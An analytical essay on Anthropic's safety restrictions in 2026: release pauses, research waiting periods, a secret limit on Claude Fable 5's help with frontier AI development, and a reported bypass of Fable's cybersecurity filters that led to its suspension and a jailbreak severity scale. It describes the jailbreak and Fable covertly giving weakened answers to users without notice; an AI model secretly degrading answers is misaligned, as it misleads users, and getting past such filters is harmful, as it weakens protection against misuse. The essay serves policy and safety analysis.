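Safeguards might also reassure investors. Ortutay (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* that Anthropic raised $81 billion when it sold shares to the public in November, the largest such offering on record. According to Nolan, the shares rose about 7% when trading opened on November 30, the day Amodei announced that the company was delaying its next model. This is weak evidence of reassurance because it covers one morning and Amodei announced several things at once. A higher share price also doesn't bring in money until the company sells more shares. Still, investors don't seem to have expected the delay to do much damage.

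Amodei treats caution as a commercial cost, writing that Anthropic has often given up revenue or "substantial chunks of our commercial lead" for its mission. He also accepts that Anthropic's success has a downside, because "being ahead also accelerates the field". He argues that a leading company can pull others towards better safety practices, which he calls a "Race to the Top". Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that if a company does this by racing to build superintelligence, it encourages others to copy the race as well as the safety practices. If so, restrictions that help Anthropic sell its models could also speed up its rivals.

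### An older argument about human feedback

In early 2023, AI safety researchers were having much the same argument about the human-feedback training behind ChatGPT. Paul Christiano had helped develop this training at OpenAI as a step towards making more powerful systems safe. Critics said it had brought dangerous systems closer by making AI more useful and profitable.

In *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023), Christiano argued that reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) had only a small effect on the pace of AI development. He reasoned that training a model to imitate good examples worked nearly as well, and that others would have developed RLHF anyway as human feedback became more valuable. He added that holding it back could have done harm, because people would have underestimated AI for longer and progress would have been more abrupt once they noticed.

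Critics disagreed, including Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, the forum where Christiano had posted the essay. They pointed out that OpenAI had used human feedback to train ChatGPT, whose popularity had set off a rush of investment. Christiano replied that ChatGPT had succeeded mainly because it was a conversational assistant that anyone could easily try.

The InstructGPT results give the critics some support. Ouyang and colleagues found that people preferred answers from a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained with human feedback to answers from the original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. Such an improvement is very valuable to a company with products to sell. But the results don't settle the dispute, because Christiano's claim was about how much human feedback added to simpler methods and what others would have done without it.

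Today's weapons filters increase sales only when a company would hesitate to release the model without them, or when a customer or government would object to their absence. Human feedback increased sales whether or not anyone was worried about safety, because it improved the model's answers, which a weapons filter does not do.

### Safeguards as a condition of release

Anthropic has used this kind of condition since 2023, when it published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy. The policy tied required safeguards to levels of ability, so a model that could help someone make a biological weapon, for example, would need stronger protection. Anthropic hoped the policy would force it to treat safeguards as requirements for training and launching new models. It says the policy led it to develop its weapons filters.

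In April 2026, Anthropic decided not to release Mythos Preview generally. It waited until June, when it judged its new filters good enough, to release Fable 5. The public got a model of this kind 15 weeks later than Anthropic's staff did. Anthropic kept developing models in the meantime, since Fable 5 and Mythos 5 came out only nine weeks after the April decision.

A developer that is short of time can also release a model with a cruder filter, as Anthropic did with Fable's first biology filter. This let the company meet its release date but made the model less useful to biologists.

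Good safeguards can also give a company a reason to continue developing models. In August, OpenAI slowed the release of its Astra model because it could not rule out that the model had reached the company's "critical" level of cybersecurity risk. It also paused some work on models. Axios reports that a few days earlier, Anthropic had said its most capable models would not require a pause if the company followed the safeguards in its 186-page report. If Anthropic would otherwise have paused, those safeguards sped up its research.

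### The pledge that Anthropic dropped

Anthropic's policy used to commit the company to pausing both the development and the deployment of its models if it couldn't put the required safeguards in place in time. It dropped this pledge on February 24, 2026, the same day it opened Mythos Preview to its staff. Semafor reports that one executive saw little sense in making such commitments alone "if competitors are blazing ahead".

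The old pledge was weaker than it sounded because it had an escape clause, as Williams and Freund point out in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. The first version of the policy let Anthropic loosen its restrictions only in an extreme emergency, such as a reckless rival being about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version let Anthropic do so whenever a rival had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's danger thresholds without equivalent safeguards. Williams and Freund had already thought Anthropic was unlikely to pause.

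Williams and Freund also explain how a pledge like this can backfire. Reaching the next threshold would have required expensive safeguards or even a pause, so Anthropic had a reason to avoid declaring that a model had reached it. They disliked the new policy at first, partly because they thought Anthropic had become more likely to release models with unacceptable risks. They later decided that an honest policy was better than a promise the company wouldn't keep, though they worry that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

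Anthropic's new policy keeps the commitment to maintain existing safeguards, including the filters for chemical and biological weapons, so it still requires restrictions on what the company's models will answer. It no longer includes a promise to stop research if the safeguards fall behind.

### What Anthropic paused in November

Nine months later, on November 30, Amodei announced that Anthropic had stopped the general release of new frontier models. Eadicicco (2026) reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that the aim is to let safety and security measures keep up with development. AppleInsider (2026) reports in *Anthropic pauses advanced AI model release to enhance safety & security* that the slower releases are meant to allow better testing, so that criminals can't easily misuse the models. Anthropic plans to resume general releases once its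 filters against misuse have improved, so the pause depends directly on content restrictions.

Amodei announced two other measures that limit research itself. Anthropic had delayed pre-training its next model by at least six weeks, until January, mainly to protect the model from theft and improve its alignment. It will also try out a 14-day waiting period after training a model that advances the frontier, during which it will not use that model for research on making future models more capable (quoted in Häggström, 2026, *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*). Neither measure is a content restriction, so any delay they cause does not come from filters or refusals.

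*Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) separates three things that a compulsory wait could block: release to the public, use inside the company, and the training of later versions. These measures are easy to confuse because people call all of them pauses. annawang prefers to block internal use. Blocking training as well would encourage developers to submit fewer versions for testing and let improved methods pile up unused, so progress could jump once training resumed.

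Some people want a company to go much further. Irving's *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* (2026) describes a pause in which a company stops all its frontier training runs, and perhaps its small-scale capabilities research too. Its staff would move to alignment and to improving products, and training would resume if no other company followed. The company could keep selling models during the pause. Under Anthropic's release pause, by contrast, research continues but the public gets no new frontier models.

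A release pause could speed up research, because the people who would have prepared a launch can do other work. Anthropic can still sell the models it has already released, so its revenue should not collapse. But if the pause lasts long enough for customers to leave for a rival's newer model, the lost revenue could outweigh the gain.

### How long the delays would last

*Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Amodei describes the six-week delay as "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, thinks the delay will hardly matter. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) gives the group's estimates of how much each measure would delay more powerful AI. *A 60-day waiting period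 would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the same group's model to estimate the delay to artificial superintelligence (ASI).

| Measure | Source | What it delays | Estimated delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six-week delay to one pre-training run | Lifland | Dangerous capabilities | 2 to 3 days |
| 14-day wait before use in research | Lifland | AI that fully automates AI research | About 2 weeks |
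| 14-day wait before use in research | Lifland | AI that can do nearly all white-collar work | About 4 weeks |
| 14-day wait before use in research | Gould and Bostock | Superintelligence | 37 days |
| 60-day wait before use in research | Gould and Bostock | Superintelligence | 126 days |
| 60- to 90-day wait before use in research | Lifland | AI that fully automates AI research | About 2 months |
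| 60- to 90-day wait before use in research | Lifland | AI that can do nearly all white-collar work | About 3.5 to 5 months |

Lifland's figures are medians from very wide ranges. Gould and Bostock's results agree fairly well with them, but this is not independent confirmation because both sets of figures come from the same model.

The six-week delay slows Anthropic's progress so little because its other research continues. Its staff can spend the six weeks testing better methods on smaller models, then use those methods in the delayed run. If Lifland is right, they will make up all but two or three of the 42 days. Lifland thinks the true slowdown is slightly longer than the model's estimate. Amodei's description could still be fair in terms of competition, since a rival might release a better model during those six weeks.

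A waiting period does more because it applies to one model after another. AI models help to build their successors, so each improvement speeds up the next. If researchers always have to use a slightly older model, every step takes longer. A very simple equation shows the effect:

A′(t) = g · A(t − w)

Here A(t) is the ability of the newest model on day t, and A′(t) is how fast that ability is growing. The wait is w days, so A(t − w) is the ability of the best model that researchers may use. The constant g sets how much a better model speeds up research.

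Suppose that without any wait, ability doubles every 60 days. Under this equation, a 14-day wait lengthens each doubling to about 69 days, and a 60-day wait to about 94. If superintelligence is four doublings away, the 14-day wait delays it by about 36 days and the 60-day wait by about 134. I chose these numbers to land near Gould and Bostock's results, and their model is far more detailed, so the match is not evidence that their results are right. But the example shows how a 14-day wait can delay superintelligence by more than 14 days.

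The total delay is shorter than the sum of the waits because researchers keep working during each wait with the best model they are already allowed to use, which is only slightly behind the newest one. Häggström imagines six more generations of Claude before AI escapes human control, and multiplies 6 by 14 to get 84 days, which assumes no progress during the waits. Gould and Bostock include that progress and get 37 days for the same 14-day wait.

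Even these modest delays depend on generous assumptions. For the 60- to 90-day wait, Lifland assumes that the rule takes effect in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model. The estimates for the 14-day wait assume that it stays in force the whole time AI is speeding up its own development, but Anthropic has promised only an experiment, and only for models that advance the frontier. The commitment also doesn't apply to other companies, so if a rival is close behind, such systems might arrive almost as soon as they would have without the wait.

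None of the estimates in the table is for a pause on general release. In the simple equation, such a pause would change nothing, because w depends on when researchers may use a model, not when the public can. It could slow research only indirectly, for example by reducing the money available for chips. It would therefore be a mistake to cite the 37 or 126 days as the research delay caused by withholding a model from the public until its filters are ready.

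### Linking research to release

Patel proposes barring companies from using a model to build its successor until the public has been using that model for at least 90 days. Patel argues that a model that isn't safe enough for the public is certainly not safe enough to design the next one, since a mistake in the design could carry over into every later model. The rule would also stop companies from keeping their best models to themselves, which Patel expects them to do increasingly as releases become costlier and internal research more valuable.

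Under Patel's rule, content restrictions would slow research much more than they do now. At present, if Anthropic's filters for a new model are three months late, its researchers can use the model in the meantime. Under the rule, they would have to wait for the filters and then another 90 days, about six months in all. Companies would have a strong reason to build good filters quickly, but also a reason to release a model with poor ones.

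AdamYedidia found most of this convincing but doubted that a trouble-free period of public use would be much evidence that a model is safe to use for building its successor. This doubt seems reasonable, because customers mostly give a model ordinary tasks, and few would give it the chance to tamper with another model's training.

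## Restrictions on help with building AI

Most content restrictions affect the pace of AI development only as a side effect, if at all, but Anthropic aimed one of its restrictions on Claude Fable 5 directly at that pace. When it released the model on June 9, 2026, it limited the help outsiders could get with building advanced AI and didn't tell them when the limit applied. After two days of complaints, it gave up the secrecy but kept the limit.

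### A limit that users could not see

Anthropic's launch announcement listed the three subjects of Fable's visible filters: cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation. A fourth subject appeared only on page 13 of the 319-page system card. Anthropic has since rewritten that passage, but *Thoughts on Claude Fable’s silent safeguards* (2026), an essay published the day after the launch, reproduces the original.

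The fourth subject was "frontier LLM development", meaning work on the most advanced large language models. Anthropic's examples were building pre-training pipelines, building systems that spread training across many chips, and designing the chips. Fable would still answer such requests, but Anthropic would make the answers less effective. Its methods included altering the request before it reached the model and adding steering vectors, which are sets of numbers that push the model's internal activations in a chosen direction. Anthropic would not notify users or pass the request to another model.

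Early prototypes of the restrictions repeatedly made the model's reasoning fail, and Anthropic saw apparent distress in the model. It found no increase in apparent distress in the version it launched.

Anthropic estimated that the limit would affect about 0.03% of traffic, mostly from fewer than 0.1% of organisations. The limit could have restricted those organisations heavily. If they sent 0.1% of all requests, about 30% of their requests would have received weakened answers, compared with about 3% if they were heavy users who sent 1% of all requests.

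### Copying a model and building one

Distillation, or copying a model through its answers, also helps rivals, but mostly helps those that have fallen behind to catch up. A developer who asks Fable to repair a training pipeline is using it as an engineer and may need only one good answer. Such help could also benefit a developer that is about to take the lead, so limiting it is more likely to affect the pace of the whole field than limiting distillation.

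Nathan Lambert, an open-model researcher who writes Interconnects, suspects that limits on copying are hard to enforce. The most valuable material for a copier is the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. Lambert thinks a developer would have to make the model much less intelligent to stop all of that reasoning from leaking. He presents this as a hypothesis because Anthropic has published too little about the copying it complains of for outsiders to check.

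### Why Anthropic restricted this work, and why in secret

Anthropic said it worried that Fable would speed up other developers, who might build equally dangerous systems "without necessarily having commensurate safeguards", though it was uncertain how severe this risk was. Its terms of service already banned using Claude to build competing models, but a ban mainly restrains people who obey it. *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that Anthropic gave a further reason after the backlash: it wanted to stop foreign adversaries from using Claude to erode the lead of the US and its allies, for example by optimising their own chips.

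The secrecy was meant to deny attackers feedback. A visible fallback shows them which requests the filter catches, and many automated jailbreaks use this kind of feedback to improve. A visible filter needs a wide safety margin to stay robust, but Anthropic said it could aim a hidden one more narrowly and release it quickly with "very few false positives".

The essay on silent safeguards asks why, if hidden limits resist jailbreaks better, Anthropic didn't use them against hackers, who seem more dangerous. One possible answer is that a secretly weakened security check could leave a hospital believing its software was secure when it wasn't. But a secretly weakened answer can also mislead an AI researcher, so the same reason counts against hiding the limit on AI development.

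### What critics objected to

Distrust spread well beyond the affected 0.03%, because nobody could tell whether a poor answer was deliberate. Suppose Fable would give poor answers to 10% of a researcher's questions anyway, and the limit secretly spoils another 1%. One in eleven poor answers would be deliberate, but the researcher would have to suspect all of them. Mowshowitz, in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, argues that openly downgrading ten times as many requests would have been less disruptive. I find this convincing, since a user who sees a notice can at least go elsewhere.

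The restrictions would have affected tests of the model in the same way. Understanding AI reports that critics feared they would prevent academics from benchmarking Fable. Someone testing how well Fable could train a small model might have measured the effect of the restrictions instead, and would have seen no fallback notice alerting them to the mistake.

Independent safety research was also at risk because it often uses the same methods as research on making models more capable. The essay describes conversations with many safety researchers, almost none of whom could tell whether their work would trigger the limit, which made them extremely hesitant to use Fable. They also couldn't report false positives they never saw, so Anthropic would have had less information to help correct them. Anthropic could also have widened the limit without outsiders noticing.

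Other critics suspected a commercial motive. In *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, Goldman (2026) quotes Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on technology policy, who wrote that the policy strengthened the argument that AI safety "has been hype to justify monopolistic behavior by labs". Lambert noticed that Anthropic had been open about its restrictions on hacking and biology but secretive about the one subject where it was restricting its competitors. In *Anthropic’s Safety Superpower*, Thompson (2026) argues that the company's belief in its own commitment to safety gives it license to favor its business aggressively. On this view, Anthropic could be sincere about safety and still adopt the rules that suit it best.

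The two motives are hard to separate, because a company afraid of faster AI and a company afraid of competition would both withhold help from rivals. Mowshowitz considers both reasons legitimate and objects only to the secrecy. A better test of motive is whether the company also restrains itself. Five days before the launch, Anthropic published an essay saying that the world should have the option to slow or pause frontier AI development. But the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #75* notes that Anthropic ruled out pausing alone, because the least cautious developers might then catch up. Only in November did Anthropic announce its trial of a 14-day wait before using new models in its own research.

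### The reversal and its cost

Late on June 10, the day after the launch, Anthropic announced that it would make the limit visible. Flagged requests to Fable would now trigger a notice and fall back to Opus 4.8, as those about hacking and biology already did. "We made the wrong tradeoff," a spokesperson told Goldman. Anthropic revised the system card the next day.

The company admitted that the change would mean more false positives while it improved the filters. One reader of the essay had already run into the new fallback when asking Fable to check and correct the mathematics in a published machine learning paper. The reader thought the work was still good and would not have known about the switch without the notice. The false positive did little harm in that case, but a hidden limit could easily have gone undetected.

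Mowshowitz reports that Ball's view softened after the reversal and that Ball now considered the remaining restrictions crude but basically necessary. Lambert welcomed the change but wrote that it did not fully repair the broken trust. The programmer Simon Willison went further in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have 'Sabotaged' AI Researchers Using Claude* (2026), writing that Anthropic would have done much better to drop this kind of refusal entirely.

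### Whom the limit could slow down

The limit doesn't apply to Anthropic, which had the strongest public model and kept full use of it for research. Willison (2026) quotes Jeremy Howard, who heads the nonprofit research group fast.ai, as saying that a company that wants to slow AI down should stop using its best model for frontier research and let everyone else use it. Howard, who doesn't want a slowdown, says the frontier would then "by definition" not advance. He is right that Anthropic's rule leaves the developer at the frontier free to keep advancing it, but "by definition" is too strong, because a rival could use the leading model to build a better one.

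Anthropic gains a fair amount from this freedom. In June it judged that AI was making its work meaningfully faster, though well under twice as fast. It attributed most of the gain to engineering rather than to choosing what to research. The restricted tasks, such as building training infrastructure, are largely engineering.

Rivals lose only the difference between Fable and the next best model they can use. One of Anthropic's tests gives a rough idea of that difference. It asks a model to make the training of a small language model run faster, and Anthropic reran it on identical hardware in June:

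| Model | Average speedup |
|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 (same underlying model as Fable 5) | 69.6 times |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 60.8 times |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 50.7 times |
| Claude Opus 4.8 (the fallback) | 32.6 times |

The fallback achieved less than half the speedup of the restricted model. However, Opus 4.8 typically stopped after one round of follow-up improvements, and its best attempts came close to the best from Opus 4.7. A persistent engineer could therefore probably get more than the average speedup from it. Speeding up a small training program is also much easier than building a frontier model.

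OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was another substitute. It scored 83.4% on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a coding test, against Fable's 84.3%. But on the hardest part of FrontierCode, which uses tasks from real software projects, it scored 5.7% against Fable's 29.3%. The largest rivals also have unreleased models, so their loss may be smaller than any comparison of public models implies.

Suppose Fable would make a rival's research 50% faster than it would be without AI, and the best substitute would make it 40% faster. Work that takes a year with Fable would then take about 391 days with the substitute, a delay of 26 days. These numbers are invented, but the delay stays modest as long as the substitute is nearly as good. The delay slows frontier progress only if the rival would otherwise have taken the lead or pushed the leader to move faster. If the rival is six months behind, the delay mainly widens the gap.

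A wider gap could still slow AI indirectly, because a company with a longer lead might feel freer to wait. But it might also use the lead to sell more and build faster, and the policy did not commit Anthropic to waiting.

Academics have fewer ways around the limit. Like any company, a university group can pay for GPT-5.5 or run an open-weight model, but it has no unreleased frontier model of its own and rarely has the staff or chips to make up for a weaker assistant. Anthropic's trusted access programs for security and biology don't obviously cover someone who studies how models learn. Anthropic reasonably replies that the limit leaves the vast majority of AI research unaffected, and an academic who does trigger it still gets Opus 4.8, the best Claude model the public had before Fable.

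Some complaints that the limit would hurt science therefore seem exaggerated. Behnam Neyshabur, who used to co-lead Anthropic's work on an AI scientist, suggested that Fable would refuse to help people build AI for cancer or Alzheimer's disease. A model that analyzes tumor scans isn't a frontier language model, so the limit would affect that work only by mistake. But under the hidden version of the limit, a cancer researcher would have had no way to find out about such a mistake.

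### What would show a slower pace

Nobody has published the trial that would give the most direct evidence. Researchers would randomly assign experienced AI engineers to use Fable with or without the limit, give them the same training problems, and compare how long they took. A third group using the best rival model would show how much of the slowdown engineers could avoid by switching models.

Anthropic could use its own records to learn, for example, whether flagged organisations gave up, rephrased their requests or cancelled their subscriptions. But it can't see whether they finished the same work with another company's model. Rivals' release dates for new models would help only if the effect were large, because a 26-day delay couldn't be told apart from delays with other causes.

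The hidden version lasted about two days, too short to have a detectable effect on anyone's progress. The visible version had barely begun when Anthropic suspended Fable on June 12, and the model didn't return until July 1. If the limit had badly hurt Chinese developers after that, open-weight models should have fallen further behind, but the estimates described earlier show no sign of this. Those estimates were made with different methods, though, and Chinese developers might have caught up even faster without the limit, so the evidence rules out only a large effect.

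The limit may have sped up some rivals. Lambert wrote that Anthropic's actions had spurred on his peers who build open models. Andrew Ng's *Open Platforms Beat Power Plays* describes businesses and governments hurrying to secure AI that nobody else can cut off, though he attributes this to the US government's actions as well as Anthropic's. Latent Space, an AI newsletter, relayed a report that usage was shifting from Anthropic to OpenAI after the backlash. Such a shift moves money from one frontier developer to another, which could change who leads without slowing the field.

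## How a reported bypass led to the suspension of Claude Fable 5

On June 12, 2026, three days after releasing Claude Fable 5, Anthropic shut the model off for every customer. Researchers at Amazon had bypassed its cybersecurity filters, and the US government had responded by barring foreign nationals from using it. Anthropic restored access on July 1 with a new filter. The company accepts that the bypass worked but denies that it gave anyone a dangerous ability. If Anthropic is right, the government took a useful tool away from millions of people and improved security very little.

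### From release to shutdown

A week before the release, President Trump signed an executive order asking AI companies to share new models with the government 30 days before releasing them. Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* reports that officials had told Anthropic that Fable would be the first test of the order. A source close to the company told Axios that Anthropic had notified the government of the release date several times and that nobody objected.

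Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports that Amazon called administration officials on the evening of Thursday, June 11, about its researchers' findings, and that at least five other companies called officials that evening or the next morning. Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic and also competes with it. According to eWeek's *Anthropic vs Washington*, the White House asked the National Security Agency (NSA) to check Amazon's work, and the NSA concluded that people could remove Fable's guardrails.

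Officials spent hours on Friday trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. An Anthropic source told Axios that the government called at 1 p.m. and gave the company 90 minutes to take the model down, citing a national security threat without giving details. The export-control directive arrived at 5:21 p.m., and users had lost access by about 10 p.m.

The directive barred every foreign national from using Fable 5 or Mythos 5. As Kahn (2026) explains in Fortune, US export rules treat giving a technology to a noncitizen as an export even if that person is in the United States, so the ban covered some of Anthropic's own staff. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. The organisations using Mythos to defend important software also lost access, although the complaint was about Fable's filters.

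### The government's reasons

The directive contained no technical details, so the public learned the government's reasons mostly from officials' remarks. David Sacks, co-chair of the president's council of science and technology advisers, gave the fullest account on June 13. According to Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026), Sacks wrote that a trusted partner had broken through the guardrails separating Fable from the unrestricted hacking abilities of Mythos. He said the administration had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the bypass or withdraw the model, and Amodei had refused. Sacks argued that a bypass that lets people operate a cyberweapon must be considered serious, and pointed out that Anthropic had lobbied the government to regulate Mythos as a cyberweapon.

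The White House called the controls "a last resort", according to the think tank CEPA. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that the controls would never have happened if Anthropic had fixed the problem or paused access instead of dismissing the bypass as isolated. A source close to Anthropic told Fox Business that the company never refused to fix anything.

Both accounts could be partly true. Anthropic announced its new filter 18 days later and could hardly have built one in 90 minutes, so the only way to meet the deadline was to take the model down. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, cites a report that Amodei resisted requests to do that, which is different from declining to repair the filter.

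Officials may also have had other reasons. Semafor's *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* reports a suspicion that a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos. Anthropic replied that the White House had not raised this suspicion when discussing the Fable bypass. If the suspicion was part of the motive, the shutdown is even weaker evidence about Fable's filters, because a group that already had Mythos would not need to get past them.

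The two sides had also quarrelled in February, when the Pentagon labelled Anthropic a "supply-chain risk" after the company refused to let it use Claude for mass surveillance or autonomous weapons. Sacks denied any connection. But Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat who thinks export limits on AI models may sometimes be justified, questioned whether "objective national security concerns" were behind the decision (CyberScoop, *Cybersecurity experts don’t think Anthropic’s Fable 5 presents a unique threat*).

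### Whether the bypass exposed anything dangerous

Amazon's researchers had got Fable to identify several software flaws and to write code showing how an attacker could exploit one of them. Anthropic then checked whether weaker models could do the same. Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 all found the same flaws. All eight models that Anthropic tried on the exploit, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, produced the same demonstration. Anthropic concluded that the bypass had worked only for requests in the safety margin, which are probably harmless but which Fable's filters block on purpose.

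Katie Moussouris, founder of the security company Luta Security, reviewed Amazon's report at Anthropic's request. Kahn reports that she found the bypass easy but considered the work it allowed to be exactly what defenders need from a model. About 100 security professionals signed an open letter asking the government to lift the controls, and they too noted that other models could do this work.

The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, was less reassured. Its *Anthropic Releases Fable, the US Government Restricts it* points out that Anthropic had judged the version without these safeguards too risky to release. If people can easily get past the safeguards, the released version could carry much the same risk, and governments do intervene when other technologies pose foreseeable dangers of that size.

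This is a good argument against relying on filters to make a dangerous model safe to sell. Whether it applies to Fable depends on what the bypass unlocked. A bypass that unlocked everything Mythos can do would make Fable as dangerous as Mythos, but one that only gets Fable to do what Haiku can already do adds almost no danger. Fox Business reported that officials believed Amazon and five other companies had found a way to unlock the model's full hacking abilities. The public evidence doesn't support that belief, because a task that eight weaker models can do doesn't demonstrate Mythos-level skill.

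But Anthropic's comparison doesn't rule out a more serious problem either. It covered only the flaws in Amazon's report, which Anthropic describes as minor and previously known. The same technique might have produced something worse on harder material. Anthropic says the technique exposed no abilities unique to Mythos, but a convincing test would have required trying it on tasks that only Mythos can do.

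The abilities that worried officials were real, although Amazon's results did not demonstrate them. In Anthropic's own tests, Mythos 5 turned known Firefox crashes into working attacks ten times as often as Opus 4.8. The open letter defending Anthropic therefore overstated its case when it claimed that models like Mythos "are not uniquely good" at finding flaws and turning them into attacks.

The term "safety margin" is also slightly generous. After the relaunch, Anthropic published a list of what Fable's cybersecurity filters should block. Anthropic classifies finding flaws that other models can also find as "low-risk dual use", which largely overlaps with the margin, and developing exploits as "high-risk dual use", which it wants to block. The single exploit demonstration probably helped nobody, since any of the other models could have written it, but it seems to fall in the high-risk category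 that the filters should have stopped.

Officials were also judging the risk by what might get through the filter next, whereas Anthropic was judging it by what already had. One official told Axios that the administration did not regard other models as national security threats because none of them exceeded the bar set by Mythos. On that view, it hardly matters that GPT-5.5 can reproduce Amazon's results, because GPT-5.5 has no comparable abilities behind its filters.

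### What one bypass can show

A single bypass proves that a filter is imperfect, which Anthropic had already admitted when it launched Fable. It is much weaker evidence about how good the filter is. Suppose that testers make 5,000 independent attempts against a filter that stops 99.9% of them. The chance that at least one gets through is:

1 − 0.999^5000 ≈ 99.3%

If a filter stops only half of all attempts, the chance that somebody gets through is practically 100%. A report that somebody got through is therefore almost as likely with an excellent filter as with a terrible one.

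How strongly a bypass counts against a filter depends on how many attempts the testers made. If they had tried only three times, the chance of a bypass would be 0.3% with the excellent filter and 87.5% with the terrible one, so a bypass would be strong evidence of a weak filter. Moussouris's finding that the Fable bypass was easy therefore counts against the filters, at least for borderline requests of this kind. It doesn't show that the filters were equally weak against someone trying to build a complete attack.

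Even an accurate bypass rate would not measure how much harm a filter prevents, because some bypasses give much more uplift than others. A bypass that worked on only one task in a hundred could matter far more than the Fable bypass if only Mythos could do that task.

Researchers at CAISI, the Commerce Department's AI testing center, have examined both the old and the new safeguards. Anthropic reports that they agree both are "extraordinarily strong", which would mean they thought well of the original filters even though they knew about the bypass. But this assessment comes from Anthropic's announcement, which includes none of CAISI's results, and the company had an obvious interest in quoting it.

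### The new filter and the return

Anthropic trained a new filter that blocks the technique in Amazon's report in over 99% of cases. In the remaining cases, Anthropic says, the model may give information that is not detailed enough to help an attacker. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* (2026) credits CAISI with verifying the 99% figure, but in its announcement Anthropic attributes only the general judgement to CAISI.

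Blocked requests fall back to Opus 4.8, which could find the same flaws and write the same demonstration. Unless Opus's safeguards stop those requests, the new filter mainly changes which model answers them. The filter could still be useful if the technique would have worked on harder tasks, where Fable is much better than Opus. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic restores Claude Fable 5 as US lifts export controls* also argues that a filter tuned to one known technique does nothing about undiscovered techniques. That may be a little too strong, because a filter can also catch close variants.

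Moussouris had predicted that nobody could meaningfully fix the bypass and that any attempt would weaken the model for defenders. Anthropic's figure suggests that the prediction about a fix was too pessimistic, at least for the reported technique, but the extra false positives in routine coding suggest that the prediction about defenders was largely right. Moussouris later complained of "trigger-happy guardrails that shoot down defenders". A Resilient Cyber writer triggered the filters while using Fable to look for research on jailbreaks, and was sent to Opus.

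On June 26, before the new filter was public, the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to more than 100 American companies and federal agencies. It lifted the controls on both models on June 30, and Fable returned worldwide the next day. Anthropic promised to give the government earlier access to its most advanced models and their safeguards, and to report significant jailbreaks to it. The Center for AI Safety's *Fable 5 Restrictions Lifted & OpenAI Limits GPT-5.6 Release* describes a letter in which Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick reportedly wrote that Anthropic had also agreed to work with the government on future releases.

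The effects soon reached OpenAI, Anthropic's main rival. On June 26 it limited its new GPT-5.6 models to a small group of partners at the government's request, reportedly because of similar worries about hacking. *Fable’s Return and Fallout* reports that the wider release followed in July. The delay was short and affected public access rather than OpenAI's own use of the models.

### A severity scale for jailbreaks

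Anthropic argued that governments and developers had no agreed way to judge how serious a jailbreak is. It drafted the Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The scale runs from CJS-0 (informative only) to CJS-4 (critical), and each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below.

Reviewers score a jailbreak on four criteria and add up the scores to get a level. They can then raise the level, for example if the developer has no quick way to fix the problem, but they can't lower it. If the first criterion, capability gain, gets a zero, the scoring stops and the jailbreak is CJS-0. A rough scoring of the Fable bypass, using the public evidence, looks like this:

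| Criterion | What raises the score | The Fable bypass |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | The output takes attackers beyond their existing tools, including other models | Zero, because weaker models produced the same results |
| Breadth | The technique works on many targets or kinds of attack | Low to medium, with several flaws but only one exploit |
| Ease of weaponisation | Turning the technique into an attack takes little effort or skill with AI models | Medium, because the bypass was easy but the researchers did some later steps by hand |
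| Discoverability | Attackers can easily find or obtain the technique | High, because it was simple and soon became public |

The result is CJS-0, despite the high score for discoverability. But if officials were right that the technique gave access to Mythos's full abilities, the scores for capability gain and breadth would also be high, and the bypass would rate near the top of the scale. The scale therefore shows that the two sides disagreed about capability gain and breadth, but it can't settle that disagreement without tests that both trust.

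Anthropic illustrates the role of capability gain with Log4Shell, a software flaw. A jailbreak that got a model to find Log4Shell in December 2021 would have been serious, assuming no other tool could find it then. The same jailbreak would score zero today because every scanner detects the flaw. This makes sense as a measure of uplift, but as all models improve, jailbreaks could unlock increasingly dangerous help and still score zero, so long as several companies' models were equally easy to misuse.

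*Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, proposes similar criteria but adds depth, meaning whether a jailbreak works only for a single question or also for a long task that the model carries out by itself. CNAS also wants CAISI and the NSA to reproduce each reported jailbreak and try it on other companies' models before the government decides how to respond. In the Fable case, these checks might have settled the main dispute before anyone shut the model down.

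Resilient Cyber compares the scale to CVSS, the standard severity score for software flaws, which organisations have often misused as a measure of risk. CVSS does not account for whether anyone is exploiting a flaw or what the affected system does. A jailbreak score could mislead people in the same way, since a jailbroken model that controls a company's servers is far more dangerous than a jailbroken customer service bot.

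Resilient Cyber also doubts that people will trust a scale run by the companies whose models are being graded. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, support the scale and want other developers to join. But they think an independent body should do the grading, because companies have an incentive to play down the severity of jailbreaks of their own models. Such a body might have helped Anthropic in June, when officials had little reason to accept the company's word that the bypass was minor.

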